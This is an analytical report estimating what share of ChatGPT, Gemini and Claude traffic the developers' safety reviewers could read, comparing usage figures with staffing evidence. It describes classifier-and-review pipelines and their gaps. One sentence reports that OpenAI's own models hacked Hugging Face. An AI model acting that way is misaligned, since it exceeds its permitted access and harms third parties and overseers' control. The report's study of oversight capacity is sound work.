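# How much AI traffic can people review? Usage at the major AI developers compared with their trust-and-safety staff

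## What is being compared, and in which units?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that together have hundreds of millions of users. Each company prohibits certain uses, such as planning violence, running scams or making sexual images of children, and has trust-and-safety staff who enforce those rules. The companies publish a fair amount about how many people use their products and how heavily, but almost nothing about how many people check that use. Comparing usage with staff numbers gives a rough estimate of how much of the traffic the staff could read if they did nothing else.

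The figures in such a comparison differ in reliability. Some are companies' own statements. Others come from journalists and court filings, often from unnamed sources. The rest are calculated from an assumption and are only as reliable as that assumption.

### From a message to a decision

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model answers within seconds or refuses, without any employee taking part. Developers train their models to refuse some requests.

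Other software scores the exchange, mostly with classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a text is to break a given rule. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude set up to detect one type of violation. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Software can also act on a score without involving any staff. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions that change how Claude responds, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from responding at all.

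A high score flags the exchange, and a user report or an outside tip can do the same. OpenAI has described the next step in two ways. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), it wrote that trained personnel assess a flagged account or conversation in context, which seems to mean every one. On its moderation page, updated a week later, it wrote that its team "may review flagged content", so it is safer not to assume that people review everything flagged. OpenAI has been more definite about unflagged exchanges in at least one category. In its account of how it combats child sexual exploitation, it wrote that expert human review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse", so a conversation of that kind that the classifier misses will not reach the experts by this route.

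The person who opens a flagged case can dismiss it, warn the user, restrict or close the account, or escalate. OpenAI escalates a limited number of cases, which staff investigate further and assess for risk against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban they think was a mistake, and someone then reviews the case again.

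A real case illustrates the later steps. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a February 2026 letter that the account then went to human review to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI closed the account and did not call the police. Eight months later the police named the same person as the suspect in a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

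About a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Victims have since sued, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled company investigators who had recommended a referral, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting.

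The dozen people involved in the decision matter when counting review work, because one flag can take up far more staff time than reading the chat.

### Users, messages, conversations and tokens

Developers report use in several units, and the choice of unit can change the picture by a factor of a thousand.

*Weekly active users* is a company's own count of the people, or accounts, that used its service at least once in a week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all day, and a person with two accounts may count twice.

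A *message* is one input from a user; the reply does not count separately. The number of messages reflects activity better than the number of users does. According to OpenAI's own study, as summarised in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), consumer ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 messages per user per week.

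A *conversation* is a series of messages and replies in one thread. Its length depends on what the person is doing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of chats from the public WildChat collection, found averages of about 1.05 turns (a message and its reply) for greetings and small talk, 1.35 for translation, and 3.13 for tutoring. The number of conversations can therefore be nearly as large as the number of messages or only about a third of it. Averages also don't show the long threads, which can be the ones that matter to a safety team. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several.

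A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads or writes. It averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Output tokens include the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, so a short reply can use many tokens.

Tokens cause the most trouble, because a large share of them can be the same text over and over. Take two people who each send one message. The first asks a short question, and question and answer together come to 300 tokens. The second asks a coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands by itself, to fix a bug. The agent opens a file of 10,000 tokens and works through 30 steps, each of which adds 500 tokens of commands and results. A model does not remember the previous step. The agent has to send it the whole history again each time, file included. If the first step takes in L tokens,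 each step adds g, and there are K steps, the total input is

K × L + g × K × (K − 1) ÷ 2

or, with these assumed numbers, 300,000 + 217,500 = 517,500 tokens. The different text in all that input comes to only 24,500 tokens.

| Unit | Short question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 1 |
| Conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Messages | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens processed | 300 | about 517,500 |
| Words a person would have to read once | about 225 | about 18,400 |

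Measurements suggest that the invented example is not far off. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models work on 500 real software bugs. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most of these tokens were old context that the model processed again. With the more expensive models, around half of the agents' file actions also repeated an earlier action on the same file. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents, text already stored from earlier steps made up 96% of all input, compared with about 95% in the invented example.

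*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if one stretch of work adds g tokens to the history and n more calls follow, those calls process n × g extra tokens in total. Developers can store the repeated part and charge less for it, which is called caching. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that this lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed.

A token total is a decent measure of the load on computers, including those that run the classifiers, which at Anthropic must handle trillions of tokens. But it overstates how much a human reviewer would have to read, since a person would read the file once and skip it after that. Counts of users and messages understate the reading because both may stay the same when a customer moves from short questions to coding agents. In the example above, that move increases the text someone would have to read to know what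 happened about eighty-fold.

### Who counts as a reviewer

The staff side needs the same care, because "human reviewers" can mean people in quite different jobs.

*Safety reviewers*, the people in the path described above, read user content to decide whether someone broke the rules or is in danger. They are the only group that belongs in the comparison without qualification. In a 2025 post that Al-Sibai quoted for the news site Futurism, OpenAI described those who handle threats against others as "a small team" authorized to ban accounts.

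*Threat investigators* work on cases rather than a queue. At OpenAI they belong to the Intelligence and Investigations group. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare them with outside data, and watch hacker forums and social media. An investigation may lead to a case study of a whole criminal network, like the one OpenAI published on a scam operation. Investigators read user content, sometimes a lot of it, but from few accounts. Counting them as if they worked through flagged chats at a steady rate would overstate how much traffic they cover.

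People who handle appeals review cases on which the company has already acted. Their work may correct mistakes, but when a person made the first decision, it doesn't increase the share of traffic that people have read.

*Quality raters* are the group most easily mistaken for safety reviewers, because they read real chats and there may be many of them. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and critique the chatbot's replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user wanted and score several versions of the reply from one to seven. The work is meant to improve the chatbot by making it flatter users less and use fewer emojis.

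Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, an Anthropic help page, says that only a small number of personnel involved in model training have access for this purpose, and that the company first separates the data from the user's ID. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers both check quality and help protect Google and the public. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops quality review of future chats, unless the user sends feedback, but review to protect Google and the public can continue.

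Raters should not be counted as safety staff. A safety reviewer needs access to an account and its history, and the power to close the account. OpenAI's contractors do not see usernames, and Google disconnects chats from the account before passing them to outside firms. A rater who comes across a threat might still pass it on, so the roles can overlap, but finding threats is not a rater's job.

Last, the size of a safety team overstates how many people review user content, because many of its staff read little of it. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes people who work on policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. An engineer who improves a classifier may well prevent more harm than a reviewer who closes accounts one at a time, but engineers and people who write usage policies add almost nothing to the amount of content a team can read.

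### The formula

With the units and the staff sorted out, the calculation is short:

**maximum review share = (reviewers × reading hours per day × items read per hour) ÷ items per day**

This report compares how many items the staff could read each day with how many pass through the service.

*Reviewers* means the safety reviewers, including contractors, who are at work on an average day. Traffic arrives seven days a week but most people work five, so using the payroll headcount would overstate how much traffic they can review.

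*Reading hours per day* is shorter than the shift. Breaks, training, meetings and the writing-up of decisions all come out of it.

*Items read per hour* is the least certain of the four terms. A one-line message takes seconds to read, a long conversation takes many minutes, and the record of a coding agent's work could take an afternoon. The numerator and denominator must count the same item, because dividing a reading rate for messages by a daily count of conversations gives a meaningless number. Software can also condense many exchanges into a summary, as Anthropic's does when it monitors for some kinds of misuse. People can read summaries much faster, but the rate here is for the original text.

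*Items per day* covers all traffic, whether or not a classifier flagged it. Dividing by flagged items instead would measure how well the company staffs its review queue. The traffic and the staff should also belong to the same service. If a company's reviewers also cover its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), but the message count covers only the consumer chatbot, the calculated share will be too high.

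The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that reviewers read new items at full speed all day and never look at anything twice. Real review is slower. OpenAI's reviewers assess flagged content together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, so one flag can require reading much of a person's history. Hard cases go to colleagues, who read the same text again. The traffic total also includes some content that staff cannot open at all.

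The *actual review share* is the share of traffic that people read. No major developer is known to publish it. Google says only that human reviewers see "a subset of chats", which is compatible with almost any figure. The actual share for safety review cannot exceed the maximum, but it could be half or a hundredth of it, and the formula does not determine which.

Developers rarely disclose how many safety reviewers they have, so the ceiling on how much traffic people can review is usually calculated from an assumed number. If the real team is three times the assumed size, the ceiling is three times as high.

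## How much use do the developers report, and how fast has it grown?

The evidence on traffic is firmer than the evidence on staffing, at least for ChatGPT. OpenAI has announced weekly user numbers every few months since late 2023, and for about a year it also published message totals. Other developers publish less, and each company uses its own unit, so nobody can add their figures together, and even ranking the companies is difficult.

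### ChatGPT's weekly users

In November 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. On 29 September 2026, he told the company's developer conference, DevDay, that it had 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, includes most of the announcements in between. The only source for July 2026 is a report, Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026), which cites internal company data. The last entry comes from a press briefing on 2 December, covered in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

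| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Stated by OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Same |
| October 2024 | 250 million | Same |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Same |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Same |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Same |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | Same |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Same |
| February 2026 | more than 900 million | Same |
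| July 2026 | close to 1 billion | Reported by Hess from internal data |
| End of August 2026 | more than 1 billion | Stated by OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Stated by Altman, noted by Engadget |
| 2 December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | Stated by OpenAI, reported by Mediasat |

That is a twelvefold rise in just under three years. The number grew 2.5-fold in the eleven months to October 2024 and 3.2-fold in the year after that. Growth slowed to 1.5-fold in the year to September 2026, but that still added about 400 million people.

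The last few entries are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI took six months to go from 900 million to a billion, then seems to have gained another 200 million within weeks. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that gain took two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI chose when to release all of these round numbers, so the dates show when it announced each mark and only roughly when it passed it.

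The unit also changed. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a billion *monthly* users, as Mediasat points out. In August it announced "more than one billion active users" in a blog post quoted by CTV News, but that sentence didn't say over what period they were counted. A reader who compared the two figures without noticing this would conclude that ChatGPT had stopped growing over the summer.

The headline announcements do not define an active user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, and leaves out under-18s and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. If the headline number includes teenagers, as it probably does, it will differ somewhat from this count.

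### Messages

The best message counts come from OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the consumer plans. Its figures are daily totals from the company's own records, averaged over a week. The count rose from 451 million messages a day in late June 2024 to 2.63 billion in late June 2025, or 5.8 times as many. Messages unrelated to work grew about eightfold over that year, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day, while messages about work grew a little more than threefold.

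The researchers used language models to sort a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, and read none of the chats themselves. The sample excluded people who had opted out of model training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions make the findings on content less useful to a safety team, which would most want to know about banned users. They don't affect the message totals, which cover everyone on the consumer plans.

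Altman said in December 2024 that users sent more than 1 billion messages a day. In July 2025 OpenAI reported over 2.5 billion a day, which is consistent with the study's 18 billion a week. Dividing each total by the number of weekly users at the time gives a rate per person.

| Date | Messages per day | Weekly users | Messages per user per week (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 451 million | not announced; 200 million in August | at least about 16 |
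| December 2024 | more than 1 billion | 300 million | at least about 23 |
| July 2025 | about 2.6 billion | about 700 million | about 26 |

The first rate is a lower bound because ChatGPT presumably had fewer than 200 million users in June 2024. With 150 million users, the rate would have been 21. So the rate per person probably rose over that year, but most of the growth in messages came from new users.

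OpenAI does not seem to have announced a message total since the summer of 2025, and has published ratios instead. In its June 2026 release, OpenAI reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. This figure comes from a 0.1% sample of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the beginning of May 2026, with activity up to the end of May. Only accounts created in the first six or seven weeks of that window were old enough to show a six-month change. OpenAI does not say how it treated people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and leaving them out would raise the figure.

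Any current total is therefore an estimate. If 1.2 billion people each send 26 messages a week, the total is about 31 billion a week, or 4.5 billion a day. If everyone had increased their use by half since July 2025, the total would be nearly 7 billion a day. That is likely too high, because several hundred million of today's users are new, and new users send fewer messages.

Fry's remarks allow only a weak check on this. He said that ChatGPT now handles about one "search-like" query for every five on Google. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion, which would be more than ChatGPT's entire message traffic in July 2025 and about 60% of the lower estimate for today, whereas in the 2025 study people were looking for information in only about a quarter of their messages.

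Either messages have grown much faster than users, or "search-like" is a broad category. Free Press Journal notes that each question that triggers a web search counts separately, and that OpenAI gave no source, period or region for the Google figure. The ratio is too imprecise to replace a message count, but it suggests that 4.5 billion a day is more likely to be too low than too high.

Some of this traffic is no longer text. Multimedia requests made up 7.8% of messages on individual plans in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Fry said that users create 1.5 billion images a week and that 250 million people a week use the voice features, which include dictation. An image may take a reviewer a second or two to judge, while a long spoken conversation takes far longer. Both can be counted in the total as ordinary messages.

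### Tokens through OpenAI's API

OpenAI reported API usage of 6 billion tokens per minute on its 2025 conference page (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, when it announced a $122 billion funding round, it reported more than 15 billion (OpenAI, 2026). A rate of 15 billion per minute is 2.5 times the earlier figure and equals 21.6 trillion tokens a day.

The usual claim that the October 2025 figure was twenty times the level of two years earlier depends on the 2023 figure Altman gave on stage. In a transcript on the note-taking site Coconote, he gives about 300 million tokens a minute, which makes the increase twentyfold. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025), typed as Altman spoke, has 200 million, which would make it thirtyfold. The transcript is a fuller record than Willison's hurried notes, but it has errors too, such as "800 people" using ChatGPT every week, where Altman must have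 said 800 million. Twentyfold is the more cautious estimate. With the same 300 million baseline, the growth from 2023 to March 2026 is fiftyfold.

In the same speech, Altman made a less informative comparison, between 2 million *weekly* developers in 2023 and 4 million who "have built with" OpenAI by 2025. The second number could include developers who were no longer active, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of active developers doubled.

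Coding agents have grown faster than anything else OpenAI reports. Codex, its coding agent, had over 2 million weekly users in March 2026, five times as many as three months before, and OpenAI said usage was rising by more than 70% a month. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer product for office tasks, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). Because the later figure combines two products, it can't be used to calculate how fast Codex alone grew.

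### Google

Google's main measure is tokens per month across all of its products and APIs. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2025 that this had risen from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion in a year. In July he told investors it was 980 trillion, and by October it had reached 1,300 trillion, about 134 times the figure for spring 2024.

Very little of this total can be converted into a number of conversations. It includes Gemini's use inside other Google products and the summaries that Google shows above its search results, which 2 billion people a month saw in mid-2025. It also includes requests from outside developers, which Pichai put at 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or about 300 trillion a month. If the two numbers cover the same period, Google's own products accounted for about three-quarters of the tokens. The Gemini chatbot's share of that three-quarters is unknown.

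OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute that month, or about 260 trillion a month. The two companies' APIs therefore handled similar volumes. Google's headline total was five times OpenAI's figure, but it included Gemini's tokens, whereas OpenAI's figure excluded ChatGPT's.

Google reported 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025, 650 million in October 2025 and more than 750 million in February 2026. These figures cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly ones because monthly counts include people who open the app only once in a month, and only Google could correct for that.

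### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Most of its recent numbers come from its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and a later amendment, which describe customers and money. Mediasat reported that the company disclosed about 40 million customers, without separating consumers from businesses. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with 950 a year earlier.

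Revenue is a rough proxy for traffic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to the amended filing cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Token use may have grown more or less than that, depending on how prices changed and which models people chose.

The filing also shows that growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which tracks how their spending changes, was about 900%. Customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much, an increase that a count of customers would not show.

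Similarweb, an outside firm that measures web traffic, estimated that Claude received 1.3 billion visits in October 2026, according to Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026). Corporate users typically log in once a day, even when they use a desktop tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a day's work by several agents could look the same as one question in a count of visits.

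The remaining three companies mostly publish monthly users, with very broad definitions:

| Developer | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | May 2025 | 1 billion a month | People who used the Meta AI assistant anywhere in Meta's apps, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | more than 100 million a month | Users of all its Copilot assistants, at home and at work, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella |
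| Microsoft | October 2025 | 150 million a month | Same |
| xAI | January 2026 | about 600 million a month | Users of the social network X and the Grok apps together, according to the company |

xAI's number is close to useless for the present purpose, because it includes everyone who opens X, whether or not they ever talk to Grok. Meta's has a milder form of the same problem. The assistant sits inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where a person can call it up while looking for something else. None of the four figures comes with a number of messages.

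Nadella said that Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build on AI models, processed more than 500 trillion tokens in the year to June 2025, about seven times as many as the year before. Many Foundry customers use OpenAI's models through it, so OpenAI's own API total may understate how much its models are used.

### Growth rates compared

The series cover different periods, so the growth factors are easier to compare as yearly rates. The last two columns are calculated from the companies' figures, assuming steady growth over each period.

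| Measure | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | November 2023 to September 2026 | 12× | about 2.3× |
| ChatGPT messages per day, consumer plans | June 2024 to June 2025 | 5.8× | 5.8× |
| OpenAI API tokens per minute | November 2023 to March 2026 | 50× | about 5× |
| Google tokens per month, all products | spring 2024 to October 2025 | 134× | about 26× |
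| Anthropic quarterly revenue | late 2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | 86× | about 13× |

The message growth rate comes from ChatGPT's fastest year and should not be used to project later growth. The number of users grew about 3.5-fold between August 2024 and July 2025 and has grown only about 1.7-fold since. Google's usage also multiplied mostly before May 2025, while the company was adding AI to products that already had billions of users.

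Still, the number of tokens has grown much faster than the number of people. Google's 134-fold growth would suggest that review has fallen much further behind than ChatGPT's twelvefold growth would. How far the share of material reviewed has fallen depends on which growth rate is closest to that of the material a person would have to read.

### Why tokens grow faster than the reading

Repeated input accounts for part of the gap. If a better model lets the agent in the earlier example run for 60 steps instead of 30, it processes 1,485,000 tokens, nearly 2.9 times as many. Counting repeated text only once, the total grows just 1.6-fold, to 39,500 tokens. So as agents work for longer, token totals increasingly overstate the growth in the amount of text to read.

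OpenAI does not say in its announcements whether the 15 billion tokens a minute include cached tokens. If they do, and if 95% of the total were repeated text, as in the example, that would still leave 750 million new tokens a minute, or more than 500 million words. The true proportion of repeated text is unknown, and it must be lower for customers who send short, separate requests.

Hidden reasoning also adds tokens. Models that produce it came into wide use after OpenAI gave its 2023 figure, so some of the growth since then is text that no user saw. The public totals do not separate this text from the answers.

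AI features inside search and email also raise the total. Someone who types a few words into Google may trigger a summary of hundreds of tokens without having chosen to use a chatbot. These requests can go wrong, but they involve little of the back-and-forth in which a person reveals a plan or a crisis.

### Agents that need no messages

User and message counts, by contrast, understate usage. In June 2026 Altman said that the heaviest token user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. Six years earlier, the top user used about 100,000 a month.

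In 2023, OpenAI's entire API would have taken five and a half hours to process 100 billion tokens. If an ordinary ChatGPT user sends 26 messages a week, and each message and its reply total 300 tokens, as in the earlier example of a short question, that user goes through about 34,000 tokens a month. The heaviest user inside OpenAI, who counts as one person in the weekly-user statistics, uses as many tokens as about 3 million of these ordinary users.

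Few people use anywhere near this much, but less extreme users can still account for much of the total. The 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work are about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. If each gave an agent one task a week of the size in the earlier example, they would use about 18 trillion tokens a week. Ordinary chat, at 26 messages per person and 300 tokens per exchange, would use about 9 trillion. The chat estimate is somewhat low because long conversations also resend their history, but 3% of users could still plausibly account for more than half of the tokens.

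The amount of work an agent does on one instruction has also changed. At the October 2025 conference, Willison watched a demonstration in which Codex had worked for more than 13 minutes on a single task, which the presenter had prepared in advance. A year later OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on personal agents that act without a prompt. They monitor a user's email and calendar for changes, and each has its own cloud computer for web tasks. They are enabled by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, according to Mediasat.

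A dot that sorts someone's email and fills in web forms overnight may add nothing to the message count, even though a safety team might want to check what it does. Altman told customers to expect more of this, and called "constant running proactive AI" the thing to prepare for over the next year. If he is right, message totals will become a less accurate measure of activity as this kind of use grows.

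The public numbers also largely leave out the developers' own use. Rai reported that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which the company values at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, the monthly value of that use has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Ignoring internal traffic is risky. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

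Messages and conversations are the most sensible units for chat, and the most recent reliable figure is ChatGPT's 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. For agents, the most useful measure would be the number of tasks or sessions, together with how much new text each one produces, but none of the totals above provides that. Developers also don't store some API traffic, so even a perfect count of that traffic would include material that no reviewer could open.

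## How many people review the traffic?

There is no reliable public count of OpenAI's safety reviewers. OpenAI describes their work without saying how many there are, and Anthropic does the same for its Safeguards team. The evidence on both companies is indirect. Journalists have found figures for related groups, such as safety researchers and contractors who rate answers. Job advertisements show which teams exist or soon will, but not how large they are. Some of the figures in circulation have no source.

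### What OpenAI has stated

OpenAI has come no closer to giving a number than "a small team", in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*. Software routes threats against other people to this team through separate channels. The phrase doesn't show who reviewed fraud, child sexual exploitation or self-harm, or whether the same people reviewed all of it.

In April 2026 OpenAI wrote of "trained personnel" instead and gave no indication of how many there were. The 2025 passage was about people who handle threats, while the 2026 one seems to cover everyone who assesses a flagged account, so the new wording doesn't show that the team had grown.

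The later post does describe a range of work. Trained reviewers sort flagged cases, investigate a few of them in depth, and look for signs of acute distress in teenagers' chats, which the company may then report to a parent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Time spent on one of these tasks can't be spent on the others, so even the total number of staff would not show how many people look for, say, planned violence.

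OpenAI has released one figure on the final stage of this process. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it gave no baseline for comparison.

The number of referrals is compatible with a team of almost any size unless we know how many flagged cases reviewers look at for each referral. If they look at 1,000, then 200 referrals mean 200,000 cases in the quarter, or about 2,200 a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and reads for six hours a day gets through 72, so the work would take about 30 people on duty each day. If they look at 10,000 cases for each referral, it would take about 300.

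The ratio may yet become public. OpenAI plans to publish safety reports from early 2027, according to Rijo. It announced the plan on 30 October 2026, according to its *Safety* news page. A report that gave the numbers of flagged cases, reviewed cases and referrals would narrow the estimate a great deal, even without staff numbers.

### What OpenAI's job advertisements add

The advertisements are better evidence of how OpenAI organises review than of how many people do it. The most informative is for a *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* on a San Francisco team that covers urgent cases across all the company's products, 24 hours a day. Analysts work rotating shifts, including nights, weekends and holidays.

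Round-the-clock cover sets a rough minimum for the number of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays or illness. In the same advertisement, OpenAI asks for expertise in at least one of four areas: content moderation, fraud and scams, risks from developers, and privacy or regulatory cases. Keeping one specialist in each area on duty at all times would take about 17 people. OpenAI may manage with fewer, because the job includes on-call duty and analysts on call at night can sleep until they are needed.

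These are senior jobs. OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience and offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus shares. Reviewing routine flags at that pay would be expensive. The analysts also check the quality of decisions to make them more consistent "across global teams", so other people elsewhere probably make the ordinary decisions.

Some of the reviewers may work in Dublin. OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* describes a job there in the company's support organisation, which serves both ChatGPT users and API customers. The analyst sets up the processes for content moderation, user reports, appeals and "human-in-the-loop labeling", in which people label examples that can be used to train or test software. The analyst also investigates some cases, but setting up these processes is different work from reading flagged chats all day.

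The Dublin analyst also works with "Vendor teams", and OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* mentions external vendors. This is the most important detail in the advertisements for counting reviewers, because if an outside firm's employees take the first look at flagged content, they will not appear in any count of OpenAI's own staff, and there could be many of them. But OpenAI does not explain what the vendors do, and they could just as well supply software or handle ordinary customer complaints.

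Growth in the trust-and-safety department does not necessarily mean more people reading chats, either. OpenAI is recruiting a *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* for a new team that will protect its advertising business and deal mostly with advertisers and their ads. It wants candidates who can design "solutions that scale beyond manual review", which suggests that it does not plan to add reviewers as fast as its advertising grows.

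### The 200 people who work on safety

A more concrete figure came out in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. About 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of a post from The Verge's live coverage. The figure presumably comes from Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, because the post goes on to summarise his description of the company's safety groups.

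If so, the figure comes from someone in a position to know, and it is the best-supported one for safety staff at OpenAI. But it is a poor guide to the number of reviewers. Kolter's list included the team that builds guardrails and evaluates models, the preparedness team, which deals with OpenAI's framework for severe risks, and the alignment team, which works on training. It also included the people who develop the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Few of the people in these groups need to read users' chats to enforce rules. The list also included "other teams focusing on investigations", which do need to read chats, but only from a few accounts.

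So a few dozen of the 200 might be safety reviewers. But The Verge's summary of the list does not mention the operations teams from the job advertisements, which OpenAI places under headings such as User Operations and Support. If Kolter's figure leaves those teams out, there could be more than 200 reviewers even without counting any vendor's staff.

A press estimate from two months earlier is similar. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, a news-summary site, gives Olson's total as about 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

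The agreement on 200 is mildly reassuring, but the two numbers may not be independent, because Mentat lists the counting method as undisclosed and both could have come from the same people at OpenAI. Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from the total leaves about 170 people at the other two companies combined. One of those is presumably Anthropic, which Olson names in the title. These 170 would also mostly be people in "safety-oriented roles", and it is unknown how many of them are reviewers.

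### Total staff as a ceiling

A company cannot have more reviewers on its payroll than it has employees. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* reports that Reuters could not immediately verify this and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The numbers are plausible but unconfirmed.

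ChatGPT had just passed 900 million weekly users at that point, or about 200,000 for every OpenAI employee, including engineers, lawyers and salespeople. This ratio uses the company's total headcount, so it does not depend on a guess about the size of the review team.

Most of the planned hires were for product development, engineering, research and sales. Over about a year, the share of open jobs that were in sales and related work also rose, from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Both companies could double in size without adding reviewers, so it would be wrong to assume that their review teams have grown in step with total staff.

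There is only a loose upper limit for the number of employees at Anthropic. If Olson's total of just over 11,000 employees includes about 4,500 at OpenAI, the other three companies had around 6,500 between them, so Anthropic must have had fewer than that.

The number of reviewers could also exceed the number of employees, because contractors are not employees. A company with 4,500 staff could in principle pay 10,000 outside reviewers. Nobody has reported anything like that at OpenAI, but it does use many outside readers for another purpose.

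### Project Lily

The best-documented readers of ChatGPT conversations are the hundreds of quality raters on Project Lily. The evidence is strong for a press report. Cox had the leaked documents and real prompts, and spoke to someone who works with the prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can reach the contractors despite its attempts to filter them out.

A contractor may see a whole conversation, with a summary of the chatbot's stored "memories" of the user above it. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the summary sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. A model called Privacy Filter strips out personal information before the contractor sees it, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little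 when context is limited.

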